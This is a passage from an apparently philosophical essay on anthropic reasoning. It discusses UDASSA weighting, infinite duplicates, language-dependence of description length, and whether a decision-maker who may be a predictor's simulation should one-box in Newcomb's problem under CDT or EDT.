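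These results assume that the shortest program uses coordinates. It might instead find the computer once and follow the computation step by step, and then thickness and speed would make little difference. Or it might pick at random among all the observers in a world who are in your state. Extra copies would then share a fixed weight, much as they do on halfing, whereas with coordinates each copy adds weight, as on thirding. No procedure can calculate the universal distribution exactly, and even guessing the shortest program is hard.

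UDASSA's main advantage is that it can handle infinitely many copies. Weatherson showed that equal credence leads to paradox when Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of Morgan. Under UDASSA, most duplicates with very long serial numbers take more bits to find, so they have less weight, and the total weight is finite. Müller uses the same branch of mathematics but does not count copies in this way, and holds that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are.

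The drawback is that people in identical states get different weights for reasons that seem to have nothing to do with them. Suppose two people wake in matching rooms, and the second room takes two more bits to locate. Each person should then be 80% confident of being in the first room. Each would accept a bet that wins $10 in the first room and loses $30 in the second, because its expected value is $2. But when both accept, one wins $10 and the other loses $30, so together they always lose $20.

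The weights also depend on the programming language. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, gave this as a reason for rejecting the theory. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own distribution, and nobody knows what could justify choosing one. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* likewise notes that "description length" has no unique value.

The usual defence is that switching languages can change the weights only by a limited factor. That is much more reassuring in science, where enough evidence will outweigh any fixed factor, than in front of the boxes, where nothing you can observe would show whether you are the simulation. A language that makes brain cells easy to describe could favour the person by ten bits more than a language that makes memory chips easy to describe, which is enough to change your choice.

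A causal reasoner who accepts UDASSA may still have good reason to take one box. If they think there is even a 1% chance that the simulation is as easy to find as the person, their credence in being the simulation is at least 0.5%, well above the threshold.

### What a fraction could measure

Someone who says that the simulation is 0.3 of a copy of you might mean that it contains 30% as much experience as you do, or that you are 30% as likely to be it as to be the person. They might also mean that changing your choice would change the probability of its making the same choice by 30 percentage points. Any of these can be true without the others, and the CDT calculation uses your credence in being the simulation.

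Comparing two predictors separates the amount of experience from its probability. One always runs a simulation on unreliable parts, which produces 0.3 of an experience. The other has a 30% chance of running a simulation that produces a whole experience, and otherwise runs nothing. The expected amount of simulated experience is the same, but the first predictor certainly produces some and the second probably produces none. If you divide your credence within each world in proportion to the experience there, your credence in being the first predictor's simulation is 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. With the second predictor, it is also about 23% on thirding, but 15% on halfing.

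A simulation can also be very likely to be you even if its choice only loosely follows yours. Suppose it is fully conscious and has the same experience as you until the last moment, but makes the same choice as you only 65% of the time, whichever choice you make. You should still be 50% confident of being the simulation, with no reduction for the loose match, and the gain from one-boxing under CDT is the same as for a perfect match. The loose match does matter under EDT, where Neal's formula lowers the gain from one-boxing to $649,350. Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, use a weight ρ that converts how a forecast responds to your policy into a credence about who you are.

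Finally, the predictor's computer could duplicate an experience without duplicating the choice. Suppose it has two sets of circuits for seeing the green walls, separate enough for each to produce its own experience, but only one set of circuits for deciding. On Bostrom's account, the second set of visual circuits adds a complete second experience of the walls. But those circuits don't choose between the boxes, so if you are choosing between them now, those circuits are not where you are.
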